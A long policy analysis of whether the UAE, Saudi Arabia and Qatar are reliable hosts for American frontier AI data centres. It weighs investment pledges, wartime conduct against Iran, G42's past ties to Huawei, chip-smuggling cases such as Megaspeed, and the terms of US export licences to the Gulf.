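Emirati diplomats stress their country's investment in the United States above other arguments. In a speech in Washington, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026), the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that his country had already invested a trillion dollars in the United States and had committed another $1.4 trillion over the next decade. In an earlier article for Fox News, he pointed out that GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker with Emirati backing, makes America's most classified microchips in New York and Vermont. By this argument, if the Pentagon can accept Emirati backing for a company that makes its chips, OpenAI can accept an Emirati host for its computing in Abu Dhabi.

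The Gulf states' AI deals also commit them to building in the United States. In *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, Sacks told Fox Business that the Gulf states must invest at least as much in the United States as they do at home. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* reports that the Emiratis and their partners have committed to build 5.7 GW of computing capacity in America, slightly more than the 5 GW planned in Abu Dhabi. But the council exists to promote such business, and the promised capacity may not be built.

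The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge also deserves some doubt. It comes to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual GDP. Its sovereign funds are big enough to raise that much by selling other assets, but governments often count existing plans in new pledges.

Money already in the United States is better evidence. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Washington could do the same to Emirati assets if Abu Dhabi betrayed it. Investments therefore give Abu Dhabi something to lose. But they also give many American companies a reason to lobby against any punishment, which makes a freeze less likely.

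Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute makes the most developed strategic case. He argues that the Gulf is an "external accelerator" whose money and energy can extend American AI faster than the United States could alone (Soliman (2026), in the primer *AI, the Gulf, and the US*). From the Gulf, American companies can reach Asia and Africa, where Chinese technology has often arrived first. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* gives the example of the UAE, which has committed $1 billion to AI infrastructure and services across Africa while American foreign aid is shrinking.

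Soliman also thinks that dependence on American chips will keep the Gulf loyal. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), he notes that the November 2025 approvals were modest. The chips allowed to each country's national champion would use only about 7% of a gigawatt, so both companies would need further approvals to get the rest. This gave them a strong reason to behave well when he was writing in January. That reason has been weaker since July, when the Commerce Department let G42 and several other approved companies buy advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Washington can withdraw that privilege, but before July it only had to withhold the next approval.

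### What did the UAE do in the war with Iran?

The best evidence for the Gulf states' reliability is the UAE's conduct in the war with Iran. Iran had aimed thousands of drone and missile strikes at the UAE by late March, according to *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026). The UAE joined the war rather than asking American forces to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran in coordination with the United States and Israel, beginning near the start of the war and ending the day after the ceasefire. Ynetnews's summary of that report lists targets including the port of Bandar Abbas, an oil refinery on Lavan Island and, in a joint strike with Israel, the petrochemical complex at Asaluyeh.

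Washington rewarded the UAE's support for the campaign, which it calls Operation Epic Fury. The Commerce Department cited that support when it eased its export controls on the UAE in July (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). The legal text, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), credits the country with a "key role" but does not describe what it did.

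The UAE's willingness to fight beside the United States despite such harm is much stronger evidence of reliability than a speech. But it is evidence of how the UAE acts against Iran, which the Emiratis had their own reasons to fight. One of the reported targets was Abu Musa, an island that Iran has held since 1971 and the UAE claims. The main fear about Gulf clusters concerns China, which did not attack the UAE and buys a great deal from it.

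In March, Sacks said that Iran would probably not be bombing Emirati data centres if they were serving China. This inference is weak because the data centres that Iran is known to have damaged belonged to Amazon, and their American ownership is enough to explain the attacks. Iran's choice of targets also cannot show what a Chinese customer might rent through a shell company, or what an Emirati official might copy in 2029.

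The war also showed how much protection the Emiratis need. Israel sent an Iron Dome air defence battery and dozens of soldiers, and the system intercepted dozens of Iranian missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel provided UAE with Iron Dome, IDF troops during Iran war*. China has no comparable forces in the region. Gulf rulers therefore have good reason to stay close to Washington, though they may also conclude that this closeness is why Iran attacked the UAE. Phenomenal World (2026), a journal of political economy, leaves open whether the alliance will bring the Gulf growth or make it acutely vulnerable.

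Abu Dhabi seems to have drawn both conclusions. By June it appeared to have helped broker peace between Washington and Tehran, despite its earlier hawkishness (Snider, 2026, in *The Strange Case of the United Arab Emirates*). In August, RFE/RL's *UAE Seeks To Ease Tensions With Iran* described a government trying to keep channels to Tehran open while strengthening its military ties with the United States and Israel. But the peace did not last, and on 2 September the UAE condemned new Iranian attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan (Vujanovic, 2026, in *UAE condemns Iran's 'hostile attacks' across region*).

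### Where has the UAE gone its own way?

Outside AI, the UAE is hedging, which means keeping close ties with rival great powers so as not to depend on either. Al Otaiba said in May, "We are not hedging," and that may well be true in AI. In late 2024, a senior official told visiting CSIS researchers that decoupling from China was necessary in "that isolated part of our economy". But China was the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023, a third more than in 2021. The two countries were also working together on drones and other military technology.

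In 2021, American intelligence concluded that China was secretly building what looked like a military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi. The Emiratis stopped the work after American officials protested, and said they had never thought it was military. Both sides of the debate can cite this case, because the UAE let China get surprisingly far but gave way once Washington objected.

The UAE abstained when the UN Security Council voted on a resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Dubai became a popular haven for Russian money. India, a democracy, abstained in the same vote.

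Sudan is the most troubling case for the security of model weights. The UAE has been accused of arming the Rapid Support Forces, a militia fighting Sudan's army. UN experts found the allegations credible, but the Emirati government denies them. In January 2025, the United States determined that the militia had committed genocide and imposed sanctions on its leader and on seven companies in the UAE linked to it. If the allegations are true, the UAE secretly pursued a policy that the United States condemned, denied it for years and kept its access to American technology. A host that had passed a model to someone else would behave in much the same way.

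Recent oil policy better supports the case that the Gulf states are reliable allies. In April 2026 the UAE, OPEC's third-largest producer, left the group (Axios' *UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production*, 2026). Truthout called the departure a boon to Trump because the Emiratis could now pump more oil and offset the shortages caused by the war. Al Otaiba presented it as a choice to join a new club built on AI and trusted partnerships. The UAE also had a simpler motive, having clashed with Saudi Arabia over its production quota for years (DW's *Why UAE's OPEC exit is a blow to Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The decision suited Washington, but it surprised nearly everyone and ended a membership of almost 60 years.

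### Is Saudi Arabia as close a partner?

Saudi Arabia also came under attack for hosting Americans during the war. Madhani, Magdy and Finley (2026) reported that in late March Iran fired six ballistic missiles and 29 drones at Prince Sultan Air Base in a single attack, and that strikes on the base wounded more than two dozen American troops in a week. The Saudis had let American aircraft fly from the base in support of the war, and let others cross their airspace.

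In early May, Trump launched Project Freedom, an operation to guide stranded ships out of the Strait of Hormuz. It surprised the Gulf governments, and Saudi Arabia refused to let American aircraft use Prince Sultan Air Base or Saudi airspace for it (Jewish Insider's *Saudi Arabia denied U.S. use of airbases for Project Freedom*, 2026). Trump dropped the operation within days. The administration cited progress in talks with Iran, according to RANE (2026), but NBC News reported that the Saudi refusal was the reason.

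Saudi sources told reporters that the ban covered only this operation, not other American access, and that Riyadh had always opposed attacks on Iran from its territory (News Central's *Saudi Arabia Bars US Forces from Airspace, Bases*). Even so, the crown prince apparently told Trump about the ban himself, and an American operation stopped. If the US military relied on models running in Riyadh, he could also object to a particular use of them during a crisis.

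Democracies have also refused the United States. In 1986, France and Spain, both NATO members, would not let American bombers cross their airspace on the way to Libya. Saudi Arabia's refusal shows that it has interests of its own, as every ally does, but it refused openly, and this is poor evidence that the Saudis would steal anything.

Saudi Arabia's wider record is more mixed than the UAE's. In October 2022, it and Russia led OPEC+ in cutting oil production targets by two million barrels a day, although the Biden administration had lobbied hard against the cut. Biden promised "consequences", but few followed. In March 2023, Riyadh restored relations with Iran in a deal that China brokered. In September 2025, it signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, a nuclear-armed country that buys most of its weapons from China. Each step made sense for a government unsure that the United States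 would defend it.

The war drove the two monarchies further apart after they had already fallen out over Yemen. i24NEWS's *UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran* describes tension between them over the risk of escalation. Washington can't treat "the Gulf" as a single ally when its two main AI partners disagree about how to deal with Iran.

### What about Qatar?

Qatar hosts about 10,000 American troops at Al Udeid, and in 2021 it took in tens of thousands of people fleeing Afghanistan on American evacuation flights. It also shares the world's largest gas field with Iran and has long housed the political leaders of Hamas, which critics call double-dealing. But Washington encouraged Qatar to host Hamas to keep a channel open to the group, and has also used Qatari mediators with the Taliban and Iran.

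Qatar also has reason to doubt the reliability of the United States. In September 2025, Israel, America's closest partner in the region, bombed a Hamas meeting in Doha. Trump then signed an order promising to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. The order goes further than any US security commitment to the UAE, but it is not a treaty, and the next president could cancel it.

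Qatar matters less to the dispute over clusters because it has fewer to offer. Soliman's primer describes Qai, a national AI company founded in late 2025, and its $20 billion joint venture with the investment firm Brookfield. At Stargate UAE's expected cost per gigawatt, $20 billion would pay for about half a gigawatt, and some of the money will go to projects in other countries. So far Qatar has mainly been an investor in frontier AI.

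### Would the Gulf turn to China if America refused?

Many defenders say that the United States should build in the Gulf even if it has doubts about its partners. They see the Gulf monarchies as "swing states" that could side with either Washington or Beijing in technology. Sacks said in May 2025 that rejecting them would "drive them into the arms of China" and create a "Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Soliman (2025), in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, warned that judging the Gulf by whether it is democratic could leave a vacuum for China to fill. He told the BBC, in *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*, that the deals "are more about China than about the Gulf".

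The worry that an overprotective United States would push Gulf buyers towards its adversaries predates the second Trump administration. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* discussed this risk in November 2024.

In 2025, the Chinese company Huawei offered its Ascend 910B, an older AI chip, to buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but only in the low thousands, and it had closed no deals by July (Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*). A 910B has about a third of the computing power of an H100, so even 5,000 of them would equal fewer than 2,000 H100s. That is less than 1% of the computing power Epoch AI expects in the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

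Huawei cannot easily offer more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would still have less than half of Nvidia's output, while China's own demand keeps growing. ChinaTalk concludes that every chip China ships to the Gulf leaves one fewer at home, which would do the United States little harm. So in 2026 the Gulf has no Chinese alternative for a frontier cluster.

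The argument is stronger for other kinds of technology and for later years. China can supply telecom networks, surveillance systems and open-weight models now, and a government that Washington had snubbed might buy more of them. Soliman concedes that the route through Beijing would be longer and more complex, but he considers it viable. The US government cites rivalry with China as a reason to build in Abu Dhabi, yet its own policy towards China could shorten that route. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028, and would help it build competing data centres abroad.

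Trump administration officials drew opposite conclusions from Huawei's efforts, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Some wanted to approve American chips quickly, before Huawei locked in customers. Others thought Nvidia's dominance let Washington demand stricter security first. The supply figures support the second view. Washington can ask a great deal of a buyer that has no other supplier, and it could refuse the Gulf a gigawatt campus while still selling it access to models and enough chips for local needs.

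Defenders say the Emiratis are committed to American technology, but also that they might defect over a smaller campus. These claims are in some tension, because if the Emiratis would defect over that, they are less reliable than Al Otaiba says. A defender can answer that partners stay loyal because they are treated well, which is true of most alliances. But that makes their loyalty conditional, and CSET warns that without continuing American leverage the Gulf projects could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

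### How long does reliability have to last?

For now, the UAE is a reliable partner on most issues that matter to the United States. It fought alongside the United States and has strong reasons to protect its supply of chips and air defences. Saudi Arabia is a more independent partner, and Qatar is a useful one that talks to all sides.

A cluster needs a host that will stay friendly for many years. The chips in Abu Dhabi's first gigawatt will probably run into the 2030s, and its buildings and power supply could last for decades. The Gulf's rulers may well outlast several American presidents. Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, is 41. This makes Gulf policy more stable than American policy, but one ruler can also reverse it. In June 2017, Saudi Arabia and the UAE cut ties with Qatar overnight and closed their borders and airspace to it, although all three hosted American forces. The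 blockade lasted three and a half years.

A friendly regime can also fall. The United States sold the shah of Iran 79 F-14 fighters, then among the best in the world, and the revolutionaries who overthrew him in 1979 kept them. Chips would lose value much faster than the fighters did. But the officials who approved those sales did not expect the shah to fall within a few years, and the Gulf monarchies look about as stable now as he did then.

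The Gulf states' record is least useful for the situation that Aschenbrenner and Amodei have in mind. Countries usually stay loyal to an ally because they expect to need it again, but a ruler who thought that one AI model would bring decisive power might not expect to. No Gulf state has faced such a large temptation, so their past conduct cannot show how they would respond. One foreign official told CSIS researchers that several Emirati leaders are "true believers" in human-level AI, and that Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, expects AI to be able to do any human job in the near future. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, Tahnoun already holds something close to the belief that would make betrayal tempting.

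A Gulf ruler might instead stay close to the United States so as to be on the winning side. A democratic host might also withdraw its cooperation. In 1966, President de Gaulle ordered American forces out of France, a founding member of NATO, because he wanted full control of French territory. He announced the decision publicly and gave them about a year to leave, whereas a host that meant to keep a frontier model would give no notice.

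## Has American AI technology leaked to China through the Gulf?

Critics of the Gulf projects look for signs that their hosts have already passed American technology to China, which would make them a poor place for a frontier cluster. There is no public case of American AI chips going from the Gulf to China in large numbers. The most serious accusation, from unnamed sources, is that G42, the Abu Dhabi company building Stargate UAE, gave Huawei software that improved Chinese missiles.

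### What would each kind of leak give China?

China can use smuggled chips for any purpose for as long as they last, and American companies can't see what the chips are used for or cut off the user. Fortune (2025) reports that US prosecutors allege the Chinese military wanted such chips for "weapons design and testing", including weapons of mass destruction.

A Chinese company that rents chips in another country has their computing power only until the contract ends, and the provider can end it early. The Chinese military would be unlikely to run secret work on foreign-owned machines. But a company that trains a model on rented chips can take the finished weights back to China. This is generally legal if the customer is not on a sanctions list and the work does not fall into a forbidden category.

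Know-how and models can give China a new capability immediately, and nobody can take them back. China could get them by stealing model weights, but also from a company that shares software in an ordinary business deal, possibly without breaking any law.

### What were G42's ties to China?

Some of these ties are documented. Huawei supplied equipment for G42's data centres. G42 also owned shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and in Honor and xFusion, two hardware makers that Huawei had sold a few years earlier. G42 confirmed all of this to the CSIS researchers who visited in late 2024. The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, found further links to Chinese technology industries in corporate records and press releases.

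The fear that American technology was flowing through these ties comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times cited them in a November 2023 report that US intelligence agencies were worried about G42 (Fortune, 2023). According to The Decoder, they feared that G42 could become a conduit to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised the company's Chinese ties with Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls it.

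Two months later, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, publicly alleged in a letter to the Commerce Department that G42 had "active relationships with blacklisted entities", including Huawei and the genetics company BGI. G42 called such partnerships "standard practice among global technology companies", Space War reports. It also said that its advanced technology strategy since 2022 had been to align with its American partners and "not to engage with Chinese companies", according to The National (2024).

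The 2022 date is hard to reconcile with G42's other statements. The company says it sold its shares in ByteDance, Honor and xFusion only in November 2023, and in December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, was still explaining why it had to choose between American and Chinese partners. Perhaps the new strategy took more than a year to carry out. Gallagher had good reason to ask, but his claim that the ties were still active in January 2024 remains an allegation.

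### Did G42 really cut those ties?

G42 seems to have thrown out its Chinese equipment. Its representatives told CSIS it had scrapped hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one admitted much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers strip out Huawei machines. Both companies wanted Washington to approve their partnership, and the UAE government paid some of the visiting researchers' travel costs, so these accounts are not fully independent evidence. But they are specific, and Microsoft would have risked a great deal by making its account up.

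G42's sale of its Chinese shares is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the shares had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. CSIS considers this more of a reorganisation than a divestment. Owning shares in a Chinese company does not give that company any technology, and American funds own ByteDance shares too. The transfer matters mainly because it makes G42's other assurances harder to trust.

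CSIS also found it odd that China, which has retaliated against other countries for removing Chinese equipment, did not complain publicly. The researchers wondered whether the two governments had a quiet agreement. A simpler explanation is that Huawei had already sold the equipment and still had other Emirati customers. In February 2024, the state-owned telecom company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei that covered data centres. At the time, e& owned 40% of Khazna, the G42 company that builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent still had infrastructure operating across the Gulf this June.

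### What did the Microsoft deal require?

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The Biden administration had held the investment back until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank critical of the Gulf deals. The security requirements also included cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, CEPA reports.

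According to press reports that CSIS cites, the deal also bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share them with other governments or militaries. Contractors for the US Defense Department test the data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, publicly called the deal a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei.

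The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* summarises a Wall Street Journal account of a veteran officer whom the CIA sent to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether it could trust G42. He reportedly examined the company's leaders, partners and security, and gradually became the person who told the Emiratis what Washington wanted them to change. G42 made changes, and American suspicions eased. An intelligence officer in Abu Dhabi could learn far more than a visiting think tank, but he also helped G42 pass his own assessment, so he was not entirely impartial.

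### Did G42 help China improve its missiles?

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 of a transfer of technology from G42 to Huawei. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* reports that the technology included software to optimise a missile's flight, and that China used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. US officials thought this would give Chinese fighter jets more time to target American ones in a war over Taiwan.

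All of this comes from unnamed sources. FDD, which wants Washington to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, calls the report unconfirmed. It is unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the software, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42's earlier statement that it had avoided Chinese companies since 2022 does not rule out the transfer, which could have happened shortly before the company changed its strategy.

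It is also uncertain whether the software was American. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report on the Trump family's business with the UAE, describes it as US technology. Middle East Eye and FDD describe it only as technology that G42 provided. If G42 or another non-American company wrote the software, American export controls might not have covered it, so the transfer may have been legal.

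The intelligence predates the Microsoft investment and the removal of the Huawei equipment, so it is not evidence that those safeguards failed. But if it is accurate, an Emirati company gave China a real military advantage without transferring any chips. The Trump administration was evidently not alarmed, since the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 less than a month after the story appeared.

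### How do smuggled chips reach China?

Large-scale smuggling apparently began after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen said that there was no public evidence of it before then, but that industry sources had told him it was under way by early 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two main methods. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy chips in bulk from manufacturers and send some of them on to China.

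CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, though the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been diverted by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Known cases account for nearly 300,000 of the median figure, and the rest is an estimate of undiscovered diversion. Two cases, involving the California server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases.

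| Case | Size | Known route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 chips, worth $2.5 billion | A front company, then brokers | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia | US investigation |
| Singapore servers | $390 million in transactions | United States to Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | Three men charged with fraud |
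| Alabama shipments | About 400 chips | Malaysia and Thailand | Four arrests |
| Ring inside the United States | About 7,000 chips sought | Directly from the United States | US criminal case |

Many of the allegations behind these figures are unproven. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say explicitly only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, although the indictment suggests they believe at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. In the Singapore case, the government said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia but that it did not know where they ended up, according to Fortune (2025).

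Epoch AI lists the people and companies involved but not every route, so its figures cannot be broken down by region. None of the companies it names appears to be from the Gulf. Press reports in early 2025 mentioned the UAE, Singapore and Malaysia as places where middlemen passed chips to China. But the large cases with a known foreign route all went through South-East Asia, and The Wire China reports that the ring inside the United States did not need a third country.

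### What does the Megaspeed case show?

Megaspeed took its current name in March 2023, as it expanded into AI cloud computing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). By November 2025, it had imported $4.6 billion worth of hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, more than OpenAI's Abilene campus was running at the end of that year. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers with the equivalent of only about 86,000 chips.

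The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

Nobody has publicly proved that the missing chips went to China. They could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not check, and Epoch AI's estimate includes the possibility that none reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November. It is also unproven that Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the inquiry, though Democrats in Congress are examining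 whether they did, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

Even if Megaspeed is innocent, the case is worrying for anyone relying on inspections. A little-known company bought billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, and more than two years after the inquiry began, the public still doesn't know where a third of them are. The agency responsible for export controls is small and spent about $55 million a year on enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers in just three reported cases had probably earned $140 million.

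### Could chips disappear from a large campus?

Defenders of the Gulf projects argue that a gigawatt campus is a very different target. David Sacks said that AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" and that a security agreement and a policy of "trust but verify" would easily deal with the problem (The National, 2025). Patel and colleagues thought that the Gulf deals raised real concerns, but that the United States could address all of them.

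Large-scale theft of chips from the Abu Dhabi campus would probably be hard to hide. Nvidia's GB200 chips come in racks of 72 that weigh about 1.4 tonnes each. The campus's first 200 MW would hold about 100,000 chips, or 1,400 racks. Half of those racks would have to disappear to match the number of chips that Megaspeed cannot account for. A thief could remove single trays instead, but a tenant such as OpenAI would soon notice that machines it was paying for had stopped responding.

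Chips are easier to divert before they reach a site or after they are replaced than while they are in use. Allen testified that smugglers have found ways to deceive inspectors, so a count of chips is reliable only if the inspections are. When a site replaces its chips, their owner, probably G42 in Abu Dhabi, has to sell or destroy the old ones. The Alabama case involved A100s, a chip from 2020, so there is still a market in China for hardware several years old. An agreement that covers only chips in use would not prevent the old ones from being resold there.

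### Could Chinese companies rent chips in the Gulf?

Critics reply that China could use the chips without taking them out of the Emirates. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports their fear that Emirati computing power could end up rented to Beijing. Inspectors could count every chip in Abu Dhabi without learning who was using them.

A Chinese customer could do the final training run of a model like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, on a small part of the campus. DeepSeek reported that V3's final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The same run would take about 12 days on 10,000 H100s, which would be 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects in the first 200 MW. Frontier models now need far more computing power than V3 did, but a customer renting that share of a large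 site for two weeks would not look unusual.

The best-known examples of such rentals come from South-East Asia. Wccftech describes Chinese engineers who carried hard drives into Malaysia and trained models on rented chips there. Google and OpenAI also reportedly sell AI services directly to blacklisted Chinese companies (Combs, 2026, *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*). Keeping clusters out of the Gulf would therefore close only one of China's several routes to American AI.

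Whether the Gulf becomes such a route depends mostly on who checks the customers. Sacks has said that American cloud companies will own and run the vast majority of the UAE's new computing power. These companies have a lot to lose from breaking American law, but the law allows them to rent to most Chinese companies. G42 told CSIS that it screens its own customers thoroughly, especially those who train frontier models, but one of its executives also complained that compliance costs were driving customers to less strict competitors. That gives G42 an incentive to relax its checks, and a Chinese customer could hide behind a shell company even if the checks stayed strict.

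### How much does the Gulf's record prove?

The lack of a major smuggling case in the Gulf is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Gulf had few chips to smuggle. From late 2023, companies needed a US licence to ship advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and Washington approved few licences before November 2025. Shipments to most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia did not need one, so smugglers had good reason to use South-East Asia whether or not Gulf companies were honest. That difference has since shrunk. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* notes that a rule published this July put the UAE in the same favoured export category as longstanding NATO allies.

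Some smuggling may also have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of diverted computing power is discovered. If investigators and journalists had the same one-in-four chance of discovering any given scheme, four schemes in the Gulf would have a 32% chance of all staying hidden, but ten would have only a 6% chance. So the record makes widespread smuggling through the Gulf unlikely but doesn't rule out a few cases.

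The smuggling record does not show that democracies are safer, either. Chips have been smuggled through Malaysia, where voters removed their government in 2018, and some of the smugglers worked in the United States. Smugglers seem to have looked for places where an unknown company could buy chips in bulk and nobody would count them afterwards. A closely watched campus in Abu Dhabi is a bad place for that, even though the United Arab Emirates is an autocracy.

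Rented computing power and shared know-how are the more realistic dangers in the Gulf. Counting racks prevents neither, and outsiders can't judge whether other safeguards would. As Soliman pointed out, the Commerce Department had not published its security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain as of January. If the missile report is true, G42 has already shared know-how that helped the Chinese military, and did so while American intelligence was watching.

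## What has the United States allowed in the Gulf, and on what terms?

Since late 2023, companies have needed a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to the Gulf, so Washington has largely decided how much computing power the region gets. In May 2025 it provisionally agreed to let the UAE import half a million chips a year, but it approved far fewer over the next 14 months. In July 2026 it stopped requiring licences for the UAE's most important buyers, though Saudi companies still need them.

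### What did the two sides agree in May 2025?

President Trump toured the Gulf that month, just after his administration said it would scrap the Biden-era diffusion rule. The biggest AI agreement was with the UAE, and the two governments seem to have published only summaries of it. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) mentions the 5 GW campus, "robust US security standards" and a working group to monitor progress. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) lists two further Emirati commitments: to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as the UAE's own, and to bring the UAE's national security rules closer to American ones.

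The US Department of Commerce said the campus's computing power was for American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments would tighten checks on customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he would authorise advanced data centres in the UAE only if operators approved by the US government ran them, giving Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division as examples (The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*).

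None of these texts includes the number of chips the UAE could buy. The usual figure, 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, comes from two unnamed sources who described a preliminary deal to Reuters (Freifeld, in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*). The deal would run until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, and American companies would share the rest. At about 500,000 chips per gigawatt, the UAE could have added one gigawatt a year and filled the campus in five years.

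Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* warned that this division would mean little if G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies rented their part. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips OpenAI uses at Stargate UAE, which would be close to that arrangement. If so, the first gigawatt alone would take five years of G42's share, unless Washington counted those chips as OpenAI's.

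Saudi Arabia's agreement was smaller. It was to get about one gigawatt of computing power, starting with an order for 18,000 Nvidia chips.

### Why did the chips take so long?

Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its investments in the United States before he approved the exports, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay*. *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, adds that both parties worried about Chinese influence in the region. Some officials also saw little reason for an "America First" government to help other countries catch up in AI.

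The first licences under the agreement went to American customers. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* reported that the Commerce Department had approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for companies such as Oracle. According to Arabian Business, the approval came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount. So the investment condition had some effect, at least while Lutnick could withhold licences.

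Trump's statements did not reliably reflect what his government was allowing. In an interview CBS broadcast on 2 November 2025, he said that no other country would get the most advanced chips. The next day, Microsoft announced that it had licences to ship the GB300, then Nvidia's best chip, to the UAE (Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025)). Microsoft would probably ship only several thousand GB300s. The Associated Press reported more than 60,000 chips, but Microsoft was counting in equivalents of the much older A100.

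Later that month, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised two of the Gulf's own companies, G42 and Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". This was about a third of what the draft deal would have given G42 every year, and less than 6% of the 600,000 chips Humain had advertised plans for over three years. By July 2026, only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42, according to Just Security.

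### Who can buy chips without a licence now?

American export law sorts countries into groups that determine which goods they can buy without a licence. The UAE used to be in two groups for countries that raise concerns, one about missiles and the other about chemical and biological weapons. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 removed it from both and put it in a group made up mostly of close American allies.

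Even after that change, the Federal Register text requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE unless the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list. Without this exception, the change would have freed every Emirati buyer from chip licences, because the Commerce Department requires them mainly for less trusted country groups. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, a law firm's note, therefore disputes press reports that the rule made such goods licence-free for the whole country.

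| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other sensitive goods, such as military items |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Often no licence |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Usual rules |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Often no licence |
| MGX | Licence, which the department intends to review favourably | Usual rules |
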